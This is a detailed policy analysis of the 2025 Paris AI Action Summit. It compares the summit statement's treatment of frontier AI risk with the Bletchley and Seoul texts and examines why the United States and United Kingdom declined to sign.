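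The OECD and its research partners ran a public consultation and an expert survey between August and October 2024. They invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements about thresholds, and 166 took part. Schuett, Choi and colleagues published the results in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* in August 2025, six months after the summit. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that a company should disclose when a model crosses one. They disagreed about how many levels there should be, how to justify them, and what else a company should do after a breach. Some doubted that thresholds were the right tool. Schuett and colleagues concluded that it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate".

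Britain's AI safety institute and the OECD held an expert session on risk thresholds at the Paris summit, described in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* on the OECD's website. Specialists from the nuclear and aviation industries met staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and several nonprofits. The news site Transformer therefore overstated its case when it wrote, in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, that Paris was supposed to build on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul but "ignored them entirely". Officials and two leading developers spent this session on one of those promises.

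Much of the discussion was about why AI is harder to regulate this way than aircraft. American aviation rules require the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely to be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can work towards that number because they have long experience of how aircraft parts fail. AI developers have few past accidents to learn from, their systems change constantly, and people can use the same system for thousands of purposes. Some participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

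Developers mostly avoid the problem by using capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires extra safeguards once a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A developer can test for that, at least roughly. Estimating how many deaths the capability would cause is much harder, because that depends on how many people would try, what else they would need and who might stop them. Several participants raised this difficulty of translating between capability and risk. The session ended with open questions about measurement, building consensus, and what should happen once a model crosses a threshold.

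This is a reasonable excuse for governments not agreeing on an acceptable probability of disaster, but a weaker one for having no proposal at all. Ministers in Seoul had already named the capabilities that worried them most, and the session's participants noted that developers were testing for a similar set: help with weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. Governments could have proposed a provisional list of capabilities that a developer must report to its home government, and revised it as the science improved. This would have required a country to write a first draft and the host to find time for ministers to discuss it.

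Later laws have made part of the companies' promise compulsory, but they let each company choose its own risk levels and don't set the common standard that governments had hoped to produce. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. California requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use.

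### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio and his colleagues published the first full International AI Safety Report on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the summit. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), from Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded, describes a team of 96 experts, including nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

The experts divided the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. People could misuse it for fraud, fake content, cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. A system could malfunction by giving unreliable or biased answers or, in the extreme case, by escaping human control. Widespread use could also harm society, for example through lost jobs, environmental damage, weaker privacy or dependence on a few companies. The report described a dilemma for governments, which may act too early on limited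 evidence or wait for better evidence and act too late, but it did not recommend policies.

The experts broadly agreed that the AI systems of the time could not cause loss of control, but they disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention. Bouverot's remark that there was no evidence of the risk "today" is close to the report's view of existing systems. But the report did not justify her leaving the subject off the agenda, because the experts' disagreement was about future systems.

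The safety report would also have suited the broader summit that France wanted, because it covered jobs, energy use and the concentration of the industry, and discussed open models at length. ITU's *AI Action Summit report* nevertheless described it as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules". The safety report was also very long, and according to the same account, a former Chinese ambassador to Britain suggested the verdict "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read").

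In the UK government's announcement of the report's launch, Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, praised the work and wanted it to continue in the long term. The announcement also said that the findings would inform discussions at the summit.

They do not seem to have informed the leaders' discussions much. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers had relegated discussion of the report to "a back room". Transformer used almost the same words and called it a side event. Both accounts are strongly critical of the summit, but Bengio's schedule is consistent with them. Hürriyet Daily News' *International report warns against loss of control over AI* records that he presented the report at the École normale supérieure, a Paris university, before the summit began. On the summit's second day, while heads of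 state were meeting at the Grand Palais, he presented it at a conference that the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) had organised with Microsoft and others.

In Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), a disappointed Bengio said the summit had "missed this opportunity". He thought the science showed major risks, on a timescale that required leaders "to take them much more seriously". Governments at Paris made little use of the shared account of the evidence, though they had welcomed the plan for it at Bletchley and many had helped choose the experts who wrote it.

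The project continued despite the first edition's poor reception. Bengio's group released a second edition, involving more than 100 experts, on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

### The institute network and the events outside the main hall

The network of AI safety institutes had started work before Paris. Its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. They agreed on common principles for assessing the risks of advanced AI and reported on a first joint test, in which several institutes ran the same evaluations on one of Meta's open models. The test was partly about method, because institutes cannot easily rely on one another's findings if they get different results from the same model. This modest technical work could continue without a summit as long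 as governments were willing to fund it.

Much of the discussion of frontier risk in Paris that week took place outside the summit venue. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, participating organisations hurriedly arranged presentations in hotels around the city on companies' safety frameworks and new security threats. Chinese experts were also in Paris calling for cooperation on AI risk. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* mentions side events that paid particular attention to loss of human control.

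The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris around the same time. *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of slides by the New Zealand academic Ali Knott, shows a broader programme than the French organisers' remarks about science fiction might suggest. The researcher Kate Crawford spoke about AI's environmental impact and wanted regulators to demand a full account of companies' energy use. Another session covered how to decide which human values an AI system should follow, and whether citizens' assemblies could help.

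Rebecca Finlay, who runs the nonprofit Partnership on AI, defended the summit, saying "the right people are here". She told Axios she was confident that important discussions about safety were taking place, even if the official results did not show much progress. This is a fair point, since the side events depended on the summit bringing company staff, officials and researchers from many countries to Paris. But the experts at those events could not adopt a risk threshold on behalf of the 27 countries that had signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

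## What the Paris statement says beside the Bletchley and Seoul texts

The main text governments adopted in Paris was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. It has six numbered paragraphs and about 800 words, less than half the length of the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the English version, with a list of signatories, on the last day of the summit.

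### Six priorities and three deliverables

Signatories framed their work mainly as development policy. They wrote that they had launched "concrete actions to advance the public interest and to bridge digital divides", in support of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They then affirmed six priorities:

- making AI accessible, so as to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
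- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- encouraging uses of AI that are good for work and for sustainable growth;
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- coordinating international governance.

Safety appears here as one of seven adjectives in the second priority.

The most substantial of the three deliverables that follow is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which was in the same part of the summit's programme as the Current AI foundation. It was meant to support shared data, open models, audits, computing power and training. A footnote in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), the official French translation, lists nine founding members: Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. Most signatories therefore welcomed a project they had not joined. All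 the EU's member states approved the statement on 6 February, but in a note attached to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), Italy reserved its position on the platform because "there are not enough details about it available to date".

The second deliverable concerns AI's energy use. Signatories said their discussions on the subject had led them to share knowledge about investment, promote more discussion and showcase efficient technology. They also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. The third deliverable is a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, which Australia joined. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the network as a voluntary platform for exchanging knowledge, building skills and holding discussions.

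These results are modest even on the subjects France had chosen. The statement has no target for energy use and no protection for workers, so its weakness on frontier risk partly reflects its weakness overall. Still, jobs and energy got observatories, which frontier risk did not.

### Governance, and "Trust and Safety"

In the fourth paragraph, signatories called for a "global reflection" on AI governance covering safety, sustainable development, innovation, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. The list also included humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, although a footnote limits the whole statement to civil uses of AI. Signatories also reaffirmed plans in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, for a regular Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent international scientific panel on AI, neither of which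 existed yet.

The fifth paragraph of the Paris statement, about 70 words long, is the only one mainly about safety. Signatories wrote that enjoying the benefits of AI "depends on advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

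Information integrity means, roughly, whether people can rely on what they read, see and hear. It is the only issue in the statement that signatories explicitly called a risk. Governments had named disinformation, cybersecurity and biotechnology as concerns at Bletchley. Of these three, only disinformation remained in the Paris statement. The heading may have encouraged this, because in the technology industry "trust and safety" usually refers to keeping fraud, abuse and illegal content off online platforms.

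### Counting the words

Counts of a few words give a rough measure of the change. They are based on the versions published by the UK government, the Australian Department of Industry and the Prime Minister of Canada, and exclude titles, headings, footnotes and signatories. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based". The figures in brackets are rates per 1,000 words.

| Text | Words (approx.) | "risk" | "frontier" | "safety" |
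|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1,135 | 18 (15.9) | 8 (7.0) | 12 (10.6) |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 682 | 4 (5.9) | 2 (2.9) | 8 (11.7) |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 1,771 | 22 (12.4) | 13 (7.3) | 20 (11.3) |
| Paris statement | 796 | 1 (1.3) | 0 (0.0) | 4 (5.0) |

Critics usually compare the Paris statement with the Bletchley declaration, and the rate at which the word "risk" appears fell by more than 90% between the two. Most of that fall had already happened by the Seoul leaders' declaration, which is a fairer comparison because leaders also adopted the Paris text. The rate fell by nearly 80% from Seoul to Paris, but the word appears only four times in the Seoul text and once in the Paris text, so one more sentence in Paris could have closed much of the gap.

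The rate for "safety" fell by only about half, but the Paris statement uses the word less substantively. Its four appearances are in the name of the Bletchley summit, in praise of past cooperation, in the phrase "Trust and Safety", and in the list of subjects for global reflection.

Word counts can overstate or understate a text's focus on safety. One of the 20 uses of "safety" in the Seoul Ministerial Statement is in the phrase "social safety nets". The Seoul Statement of Intent doesn't use "frontier" and uses "risk" only once, although the whole document is about the science of AI safety. "Inclusive" appears six times in the Bletchley Declaration and four times in the body of the Paris statement, or about five times per 1,000 words in both, although only the Paris statement has it in the title.

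A count also can't show what officials were doing outside the text. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports that the summit's "Trust in AI" track worked on the safety institutes' network, the International AI Safety Report and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The network also held its second meeting in Paris. So governments had not abandoned this work, though they left the network and the report out of the statement their leaders endorsed.

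### What governments committed themselves to

A comparison of substance is more informative, and less kind to Paris.

| Subject | Bletchley | Seoul leaders | Seoul ministers | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Misuse and loss of control of frontier models, with potential for catastrophic harm | A "broad range of risks" | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight | Risks to information integrity |
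| Developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | A "particular responsibility"; company commitments noted | A "particular responsibility"; work with governments on safeguards | Voluntary commitments noted |
| Testing | Better measures and testing tools | Support for safety institutes | Credible outside evaluation; shared guidelines | Nothing on frontier models |
| Risk thresholds | None | None | Aim of proposals before Paris | None |
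| Next steps on risk | A research network; future safety summits | Cooperation among institutes | Thresholds; the final safety report | Information integrity; transparency; a UN panel and dialogue |

The Paris statement does not define frontier AI or any other class of powerful model. It uses the term "AI" throughout, which suits a text about access and jobs. But a hospital's scheduling software and a model that could help someone make a biological weapon need very different precautions, and the Bletchley definition had at least begun to distinguish between them.

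The statement's signatories also ask nothing of AI companies. They merely "note" the companies' voluntary commitments, a word diplomats use to record that something exists without approving or disapproving of it. Leaders in Seoul had used the same verb about the same commitments, but the companies had only just made them. By the Paris summit, the promised frameworks were due, and six of the original sixteen companies had fallen short. Governments could have welcomed the frameworks that existed and asked for the rest.

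The Paris statement comes closest to addressing testing when it lists "audit" among the activities that the new public-interest platform would support. That support could produce useful tools, but it is aimed at public-interest projects and does not commit any government to evaluating frontier models.

The Paris statement departs most clearly from Seoul by omitting thresholds. Ministers had hoped to have proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit, but the statement contains no proposal, no explanation and no new date. The work was difficult, and governments could reasonably have written that they needed more time. Doing so would have kept the task on the agenda and made somebody responsible for it.

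The signatories looked forward to follow-up at a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum on ethics in Thailand, the 2025 World AI Conference and the UN's AI for Good summit. They did not mention another meeting in their own series, although *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) reported two days later that India would host one. They also left out the International AI Safety Report. The planned UN panel might eventually do similar work with broader political backing, but the signatories passed over an assessment that was already available in favour of a panel that had no members.

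The text of the Paris statement was a retreat on frontier risk, very large compared with the Seoul ministers' statement and moderate compared with the Seoul leaders' declaration. The leaders' declaration could be vaguer because its annex and the ministers' statement supplied the detail. The Paris statement appears to have had no such companion documents.

### What Paris added

The Paris statement somewhat overstates its novelty when it says signatories discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time". Ministers in Seoul had already encouraged developers to consider energy and resource consumption, and had recommended low-power chips and environmentally friendly data centres. Paris did move the subject from ministers to leaders and add an observatory to collect evidence.

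The environmental language is narrower than the statement's title suggests. An article published by eTrade for all, a development partnership led by the UN's trade body, notes that the final text omits climate and that environmental concerns were reduced to energy. The article links this to French influence, given the country's large nuclear industry. The Bletchley Declaration had mentioned climate, but only as a field in which AI might help.

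Seoul's ministers had discussed work mostly in terms of training people to use AI. The Paris signatories also covered working conditions and "social dialogue", meaning talks between employers, unions and governments. These additions matter to far more people than a frontier model's test results do, at least for now, but the signatories promised only to study AI's effects on work and share what they learned.

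Market concentration is the most interesting addition, because none of the earlier texts mentions it. Seoul's ministers had wanted small firms and universities to have better access to AI resources, but had not described the dominance of a few companies as a problem. The Paris statement's English wording is garbled. Signatories favoured "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development", which could mean that concentration drives recovery. The Élysée's French translation makes clear that avoiding concentration would help industry recover. The statement includes no measure for preventing concentration, such as cooperation between competition authorities.

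Paris was also the first summit at which signatories singled out open AI models for support. They added that such models should comply with each country's rules, but did not discuss what a developer should check before releasing one. A line about testing before release would have served both the new agenda and the old one.

### How the drafts changed

Drafting took at least two months. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that member states authorised the European Commission to negotiate on 2 December 2024. Their delegates then discussed successive drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and the Commission submitted what it called the final version on 4 February.

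The early plans were more ambitious. Frank Hersey, a reporter for MLex, saw a draft closing statement in December 2024. His article *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024) reports that the organisers hoped for an international consensus on a system of AI governance and a new global forum to go with it. The forum would have received contributions from the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative on responsible AI) and the network of safety institutes, giving the institutes a regular route to governments. The signed statement includes neither the forum nor the network.

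An early draft also committed signatories to monitoring companies' voluntary commitments. Hersey reported after the summit that it called for "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved on the voluntary commitments". In the final version, signatories only noted that the commitments existed. This is probably the most important known change for frontier risk. Monitoring by governments would not have produced shared thresholds, but it would have made the missing frameworks harder to ignore.

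Transformer's *Leaked* published the complete draft of 30 January, which differs only trivially from the signed version. The draft gave the number of participating countries as "XX", where the signed version has "over 100". It already had the same six priorities, the same three deliverables and the same single mention of risk, and Transformer pointed out that thresholds were "entirely absent".

Negotiators were still adjusting the governance paragraph a week later. In the copy that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February, signatories had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the leaked draft and the signed statement, they instead take note of discussions in international forums, which also commits them to little.

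Nobody has publicly shown who removed the stronger wording, or why. One plausible explanation is the number of countries involved. Jessica Galissaire, who said she was familiar with the diplomatic side of such talks, told Euronews (2025) that finding the "smallest common denominator" among so many countries often leads to weak statements or even platitudes. CSIS also thought the summit's larger size made consensus much harder. The drafts offer some support for this view, because negotiators had also scaled back their ambitions on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance, as Hersey (2025) reported on 4 February in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*.

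But size cannot fully explain the difference. China and 22 other countries joined both the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris statement, so they had already accepted language about catastrophic harm. If some newcomers objected to repeating it, France could have offered a second text to willing governments, as South Korea and Britain had in effect done with the ministers' statement. France led the drafting, and its organisers had made clear for months that they did not want loss of control on the agenda. It seems likely that their first draft said little about frontier risk and that negotiators then removed some of what it did say.

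The Paris text's title is weaker evidence of reduced ambition, although the eTrade for all article treats the choice of "statement" over "declaration" as a deliberate step down. The strongest language on risk in the summit series came from the Seoul ministers' "statement", and the Élysée used *déclaration* in its own French translation of the Paris text.

### Who signed

Published counts of signatories range from 57 to 62. The best-supported figure is 58 states, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The lists published by the Prime Minister of Canada and in the Élysée's French translation are identical, and MLex's *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China* (2025) gives the same total. Semafor's figure of "more than 60 governments" was therefore slightly too high.

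Much of the confusion probably comes from another list, published in an English press release from the Élysée also dated 11 February. It has 73 numbered entries. Estonia appears twice and Cambodia is missing, so the first 58 entries name only 57 states. The next four are UNESCO, the UN, the European Commission and the African Union Commission. That makes 62 entries, or 61 without the second Estonia, which may be why CSIS gives the total as 61 "countries and regional blocs". The remaining entries include the OECD, several research institutes and campaign groups, and one company, Hugging Face. The shorter list leaves out all of these organisations. It also corrects the Estonia mistake, so it is presumably the later one.

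Support for a summit text rose from 28 countries at Bletchley to 58 at Paris, but only 13 of the 58 had no previous part in these agreements: Armenia, Cambodia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Monaco, Morocco, Norway, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. Another 21 had not individually joined the Bletchley Declaration or either of the main Seoul texts, but the EU had represented them as member states at both earlier summits. The African Union Commission was also new. These additions were a real gain for a summit that aimed to include more of the world, especially in Africa, though they were far fewer than the 119 countries outside the major AI initiatives.

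Six parties to the Bletchley Declaration did not sign the Paris statement: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye. All six had also signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The other 21 countries whose ministers signed in Seoul accepted the Paris statement, which lacks the passages on weapons and loss of control that they had agreed to nine months earlier.

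A country's absence from the list does not prove that it refused to sign. MLex reported that around 100 countries took part in the summit, so about 40 did not sign, and some may have lacked the authority or time to decide. The Élysée said on the day that more countries could still join, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). The lists therefore do not show whether Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye objected to anything in the text. The United States and Britain deliberately chose not to sign, for what CSIS considers very different reasons.

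## Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

The American government gave no formal reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement. The British government gave one the same day and was still repeating it five months later, but ministers did not name the wording they objected to. Any explanation of either refusal therefore relies partly on anonymous officials and guesswork, more so for the United States.

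### A new government in Washington

Joe Biden's administration helped draft the statement, according to Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast*, but Biden left office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit. The same day, Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump signed his own AI order on 23 January, and the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* describes Vance's position in Paris as in line with it.

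By early February, the new administration had also scrapped one AI policy and was still preparing an AI action plan, for which it had only just asked the public for ideas. Endorsing a text that the previous administration had helped to write would have been awkward at that point, almost regardless of the text's content.

The refusal surprised few people who had seen the draft. When Transformer leaked it, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI safety institute, said that signing a similar statement would not be in the new US administration's interests. By 10 February, sources had told Axios that the United States was unlikely to sign the current version.

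### What Vance argued

JD Vance gave the fullest public account of the administration's thinking in a speech of about 15 minutes on 11 February, transcribed in full in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He began by noting that an earlier summit had been named after AI safety, and said his own subject was "AI opportunity". He thought conferences on new technology were often too averse to risk, and that AI called for the opposite attitude.

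His first concern was American leadership. He promised that developers would build the most powerful AI systems in the United States, using chips designed and made there. He welcomed other countries as partners, as long as international rules encouraged the technology instead of strangling it. This was the closest he came to the subject of the Paris statement.

Vance then warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. His main examples were European: the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. He complained that smaller firms faced endless legal costs under the GDPR and that some blocked European users. He also said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Heise's *AI summit in Paris* reports that he sharply criticised the EU's AI Act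 too, but he does not name it in the transcript. Neither of the laws he named is mainly about frontier models, and the Paris statement placed no obligations on companies. Most of his complaint was about EU regulation, which France could not have addressed by changing the statement.

Vance also argued that the companies asking for regulation were very often those with an existing advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" requests safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether those rules would benefit the public or the company. The question is sensible because a large company can afford lawyers and testing teams that a start-up cannot, so rules that apply to both may protect the large company from competition. But a danger may be real whatever a company's motives for describing it. The argument is also weaker against the risk thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul,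 which Vance did not mention. Those thresholds would have applied mainly to the small number of well-funded companies building frontier models.

He also accused governments, businesses and nonprofits of using AI to advance "ahistorical social agendas", citing image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. He promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias and would never restrict citizens' right to free speech.

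Vance did take some dangers seriously. He said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and he promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". Like the Bletchley signatories, he treated some capabilities as dangerous. But he proposed to keep them away from adversaries, and did not discuss what might go wrong with a powerful model in American hands.

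Vance said that AI would "never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers had missed the point. The Paris signatories were less certain, and had set up a network of observatories to study the question. He also complained that friendly countries were driving reliable power off their grids. In the speech's best-known line, he said that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

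Vance ended with a story about holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones. He added that this did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window, but focus matters". The qualification was thin, since he named no safety work that his government would continue, but he did not dismiss safety entirely.

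In his speech, Vance did not mention the statement that his government was declining to sign, and he did not attack the French agenda. He said he was pleased to see a "deregulatory flavor" in many of the summit's conversations, and according to the University of Arizona's account, he endorsed Macron's emphasis on opportunity. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, quotes the speech to explain why the United States declined. This explanation is a reasonable inference, but Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, reported more precisely that the United States "declined to set out its reasons".

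### What American officials reportedly objected to

Several news organisations reported more specific objections, mostly from unnamed sources. According to Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a copy of a Times report, the Trump administration had pushed France to remove references to "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI, along with the phrase "taking into account international frameworks". Heise, citing Politico, also identified the calls for sustainable and inclusive AI as the obstacle.

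The Financial Times gave a slightly different account, relayed in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. An official from a country that signed, who attended the talks, told the newspaper that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. This is probably the best available evidence on the American position, because the official saw the negotiations first-hand. But the official was anonymous and came from another government, which may not have fully understood American motives.

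In a commentary for RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described a third set of demands. He wrote that The Times had reported, on the first day of the summit, an American condition that the statement not refer to existential risk, AI's environmental impacts or the United Nations. If this is right, the United States may have been responsible for the lack of any language on catastrophic harm. But Ó hÉigeartaigh summarises the report in one sentence without quoting it, and the Times article from the next day that Storyfa copied does not mention a demand about existential risk or the UN.

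The leaked draft of 30 January makes it possible to check these reports against the text.

| Reported American objection | Draft of 30 January | Signed statement |
|---|---|---|
| "Inclusive" and "sustainable" | Both in the title | Both in the title |
| "Taking into account international frameworks" | Included | Included |
| Coordination in international governance | One of six priorities | One of six priorities |
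| The United Nations | Included | Included |
| Environmental impacts | Included, mainly as energy use | Included, mainly as energy use |
| Existential risk | Absent | Absent |

France does not appear to have conceded any of these points after 30 January. The statement kept everything the Americans reportedly wanted to remove, except for existential risk, which was already missing from the draft. This is consistent with the American refusal to sign, since a government that had won the changes it wanted would have had less reason to refuse. It also means that last-minute American pressure cannot explain why leaders adopted a text with nothing about catastrophic harm.

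Earlier pressure is harder to rule out. Trump had been president for ten days when the leaked draft was written, so his officials could have raised the subject by then. The French organisers could also have cut sensitive passages to try to keep Washington's support. But Anne Bouverot had been arguing against a focus on existential risk since July 2024, when Biden's government was still contributing to the summit series. France had its own reasons for leaving the subject out, and the American demand, if there was one, would mainly have made it harder for anyone else to put it back.

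The reported objections to "inclusive" and "sustainable" are easier to believe because they match Vance's complaints about social agendas and energy policy, although he used neither word. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports widespread speculation that language on diversity and inclusivity contributed to the refusal because it ran counter to the Trump administration's priorities. The United States had accepted the word "inclusive" at Bletchley, but the administration had since changed. Unique Tokens quotes Keegan McBride, who studies the geopolitics of AI at Oxford, calling Vance's speech "a 180-degree turnaround" from the Biden administration.

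The United States may also have been reluctant to sign alongside China, although the Biden administration had done so at Bletchley. Vance warned in his speech that working with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term", and The Times reported that he had walked out of a gala dinner in protest at comments by China. None of the officials quoted in these reports gave China as a reason for not signing.

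### The British explanation, February to July 2025

Until the last day, Britain's public position was less settled than America's. Keir Starmer sent Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, to Paris instead of going himself. On 10 February, when the American objections were already public, Kyle told Politico that Britain was "in negotiations" and "engaging fully with the French", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. He also called the United States an "unignorable force".

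The British government explained its refusal more fully over several hours that day. At lunchtime Downing Street would not comment on "live" discussions, according to LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025). It then said that Britain "hadn't been able to agree all parts of the leaders' declaration" and would only sign what was in the national interest. Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration*, which relays an early BBC report, notes that Downing Street had not specified which parts.

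The explanation that became official came in the afternoon, when a spokesman said the declaration "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) also quotes him saying that it "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security". That evening Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, was less specific, telling Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), in *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with".

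Members of Parliament and peers spent the next five months trying to learn more. On 12 February, one of them asked whether the government intended to suggest any amendments to the declaration. In his written answer two weeks later, Lord Vallance, a science minister, repeated the points about governance and national security and ignored the part about amendments. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, includes the exchange in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

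Clark's written answer of 7 March, published by Parallel Parliament, is the most informative of the series. Asked how the refusal might affect Britain's reputation, she replied that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" reflecting a balance between opportunity and security, but had not reached agreement on all parts. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's impact on the workforce. Britain had therefore tried to change the statement, which makes a last-minute decision to stay out less likely. But Clark did not say what text Britain had proposed or who had rejected it.

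In the House of Lords on 29 April, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether the government was going backwards, since Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit and signed the Seoul text. Vallance said it was "most certainly not", and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. Baroness Kramer then asked which words the government had wanted to remove. Vallance named none, but said he was "very happy to write" to her with "the precise details", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament.

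On 7 July the Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, asked why Britain had not signed, during an exchange about AI and the news media. Baroness Twycross, the minister whose brief was gambling and heritage, answered and also offered to write, as Parallel Parliament records. In her letter of 24 July, Twycross (2025) repeated the February explanation almost word for word and did not identify any disputed phrase. She added that the government still planned to legislate on AI, and that any law must fit "within a broader global approach to AI security".

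### How well the British reason fits the text

Britain's complaint about national security has a fair basis, because the statement leaves out the dangers from weapons and loss of control that ministers had described in Seoul. Britain had good reason to notice the omission, since it had co-hosted the Seoul summit and had one of the world's strongest teams for testing AI models.

The footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI addresses the British complaint about national security only if ministers were thinking of military or intelligence systems, and they did not say which kind of security question they meant. Civil products can also create national security problems, as when a criminal uses a commercial model to attack a hospital's computers or a terrorist asks one for help with a pathogen. France could have included both dangers in the statement without going beyond the footnote.

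"Practical clarity on global governance" is a more ambiguous phrase. Law Gazette took it to mean that Britain found the text "too wishy-washy", and the governance paragraph is vague. But a government could also want clarity because it was nervous about where an open-ended process might lead, particularly one involving the UN. A Financial Times report, as copied by Unique Tokens, gives some support to this second reading. It quotes a person close to the British government who suggested that the wording was "too restrictive".

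That remark is hard to reconcile with the official explanation or with the statement, which restricts almost nothing. The person may have been thinking of a particular topic, perhaps intellectual property, whose protection the signatories listed as a subject for global reflection. Britain was then consulting on whether to let AI developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, as Law Gazette describes. This is only a guess, because no minister linked the consultation to the refusal.

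Britain did accept a text on sustainability on the same day, so it presumably did not share the reported American objection to the word. It also signed an agreement on the workforce, a main theme of the French programme. These choices suggest that Britain objected to something specific in the leaders' statement, or to the idea of signing it, rather than to the summit's broader agenda.

The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the declaration the British government disagreed with. His puzzlement is understandable, because both official complaints were about what the text lacked. Governments often sign declarations they consider incomplete, and Britain had accepted vague language on governance at the Bletchley summit, which it hosted. The official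 reason better explains Britain's dislike of the Paris statement than its unusual decision not to sign.

### Was Britain following the United States?

Many observers concluded that Britain did not sign because it wanted to please Washington. The Times wrote that Downing Street "appears to have sided with" the Americans. Figueiredo and Hersey reported speculation that Britain mostly wanted to encourage further engagement with the United States. Heise cited reports that the British government did not want to oppose the Americans and thought a joint declaration made sense only if the leading AI nation supported it.

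Britain had clear reasons to avoid a quarrel with the United States. Trump had just decided to impose steel and aluminium tariffs that would affect British exports, and the BBC understood that Britain would not immediately retaliate. In January the government had published an AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes as a vision of Britain as an "AI Superpower" by 2030. Such a plan would be hard to carry out without American investment. UKAI, a trade association for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners".

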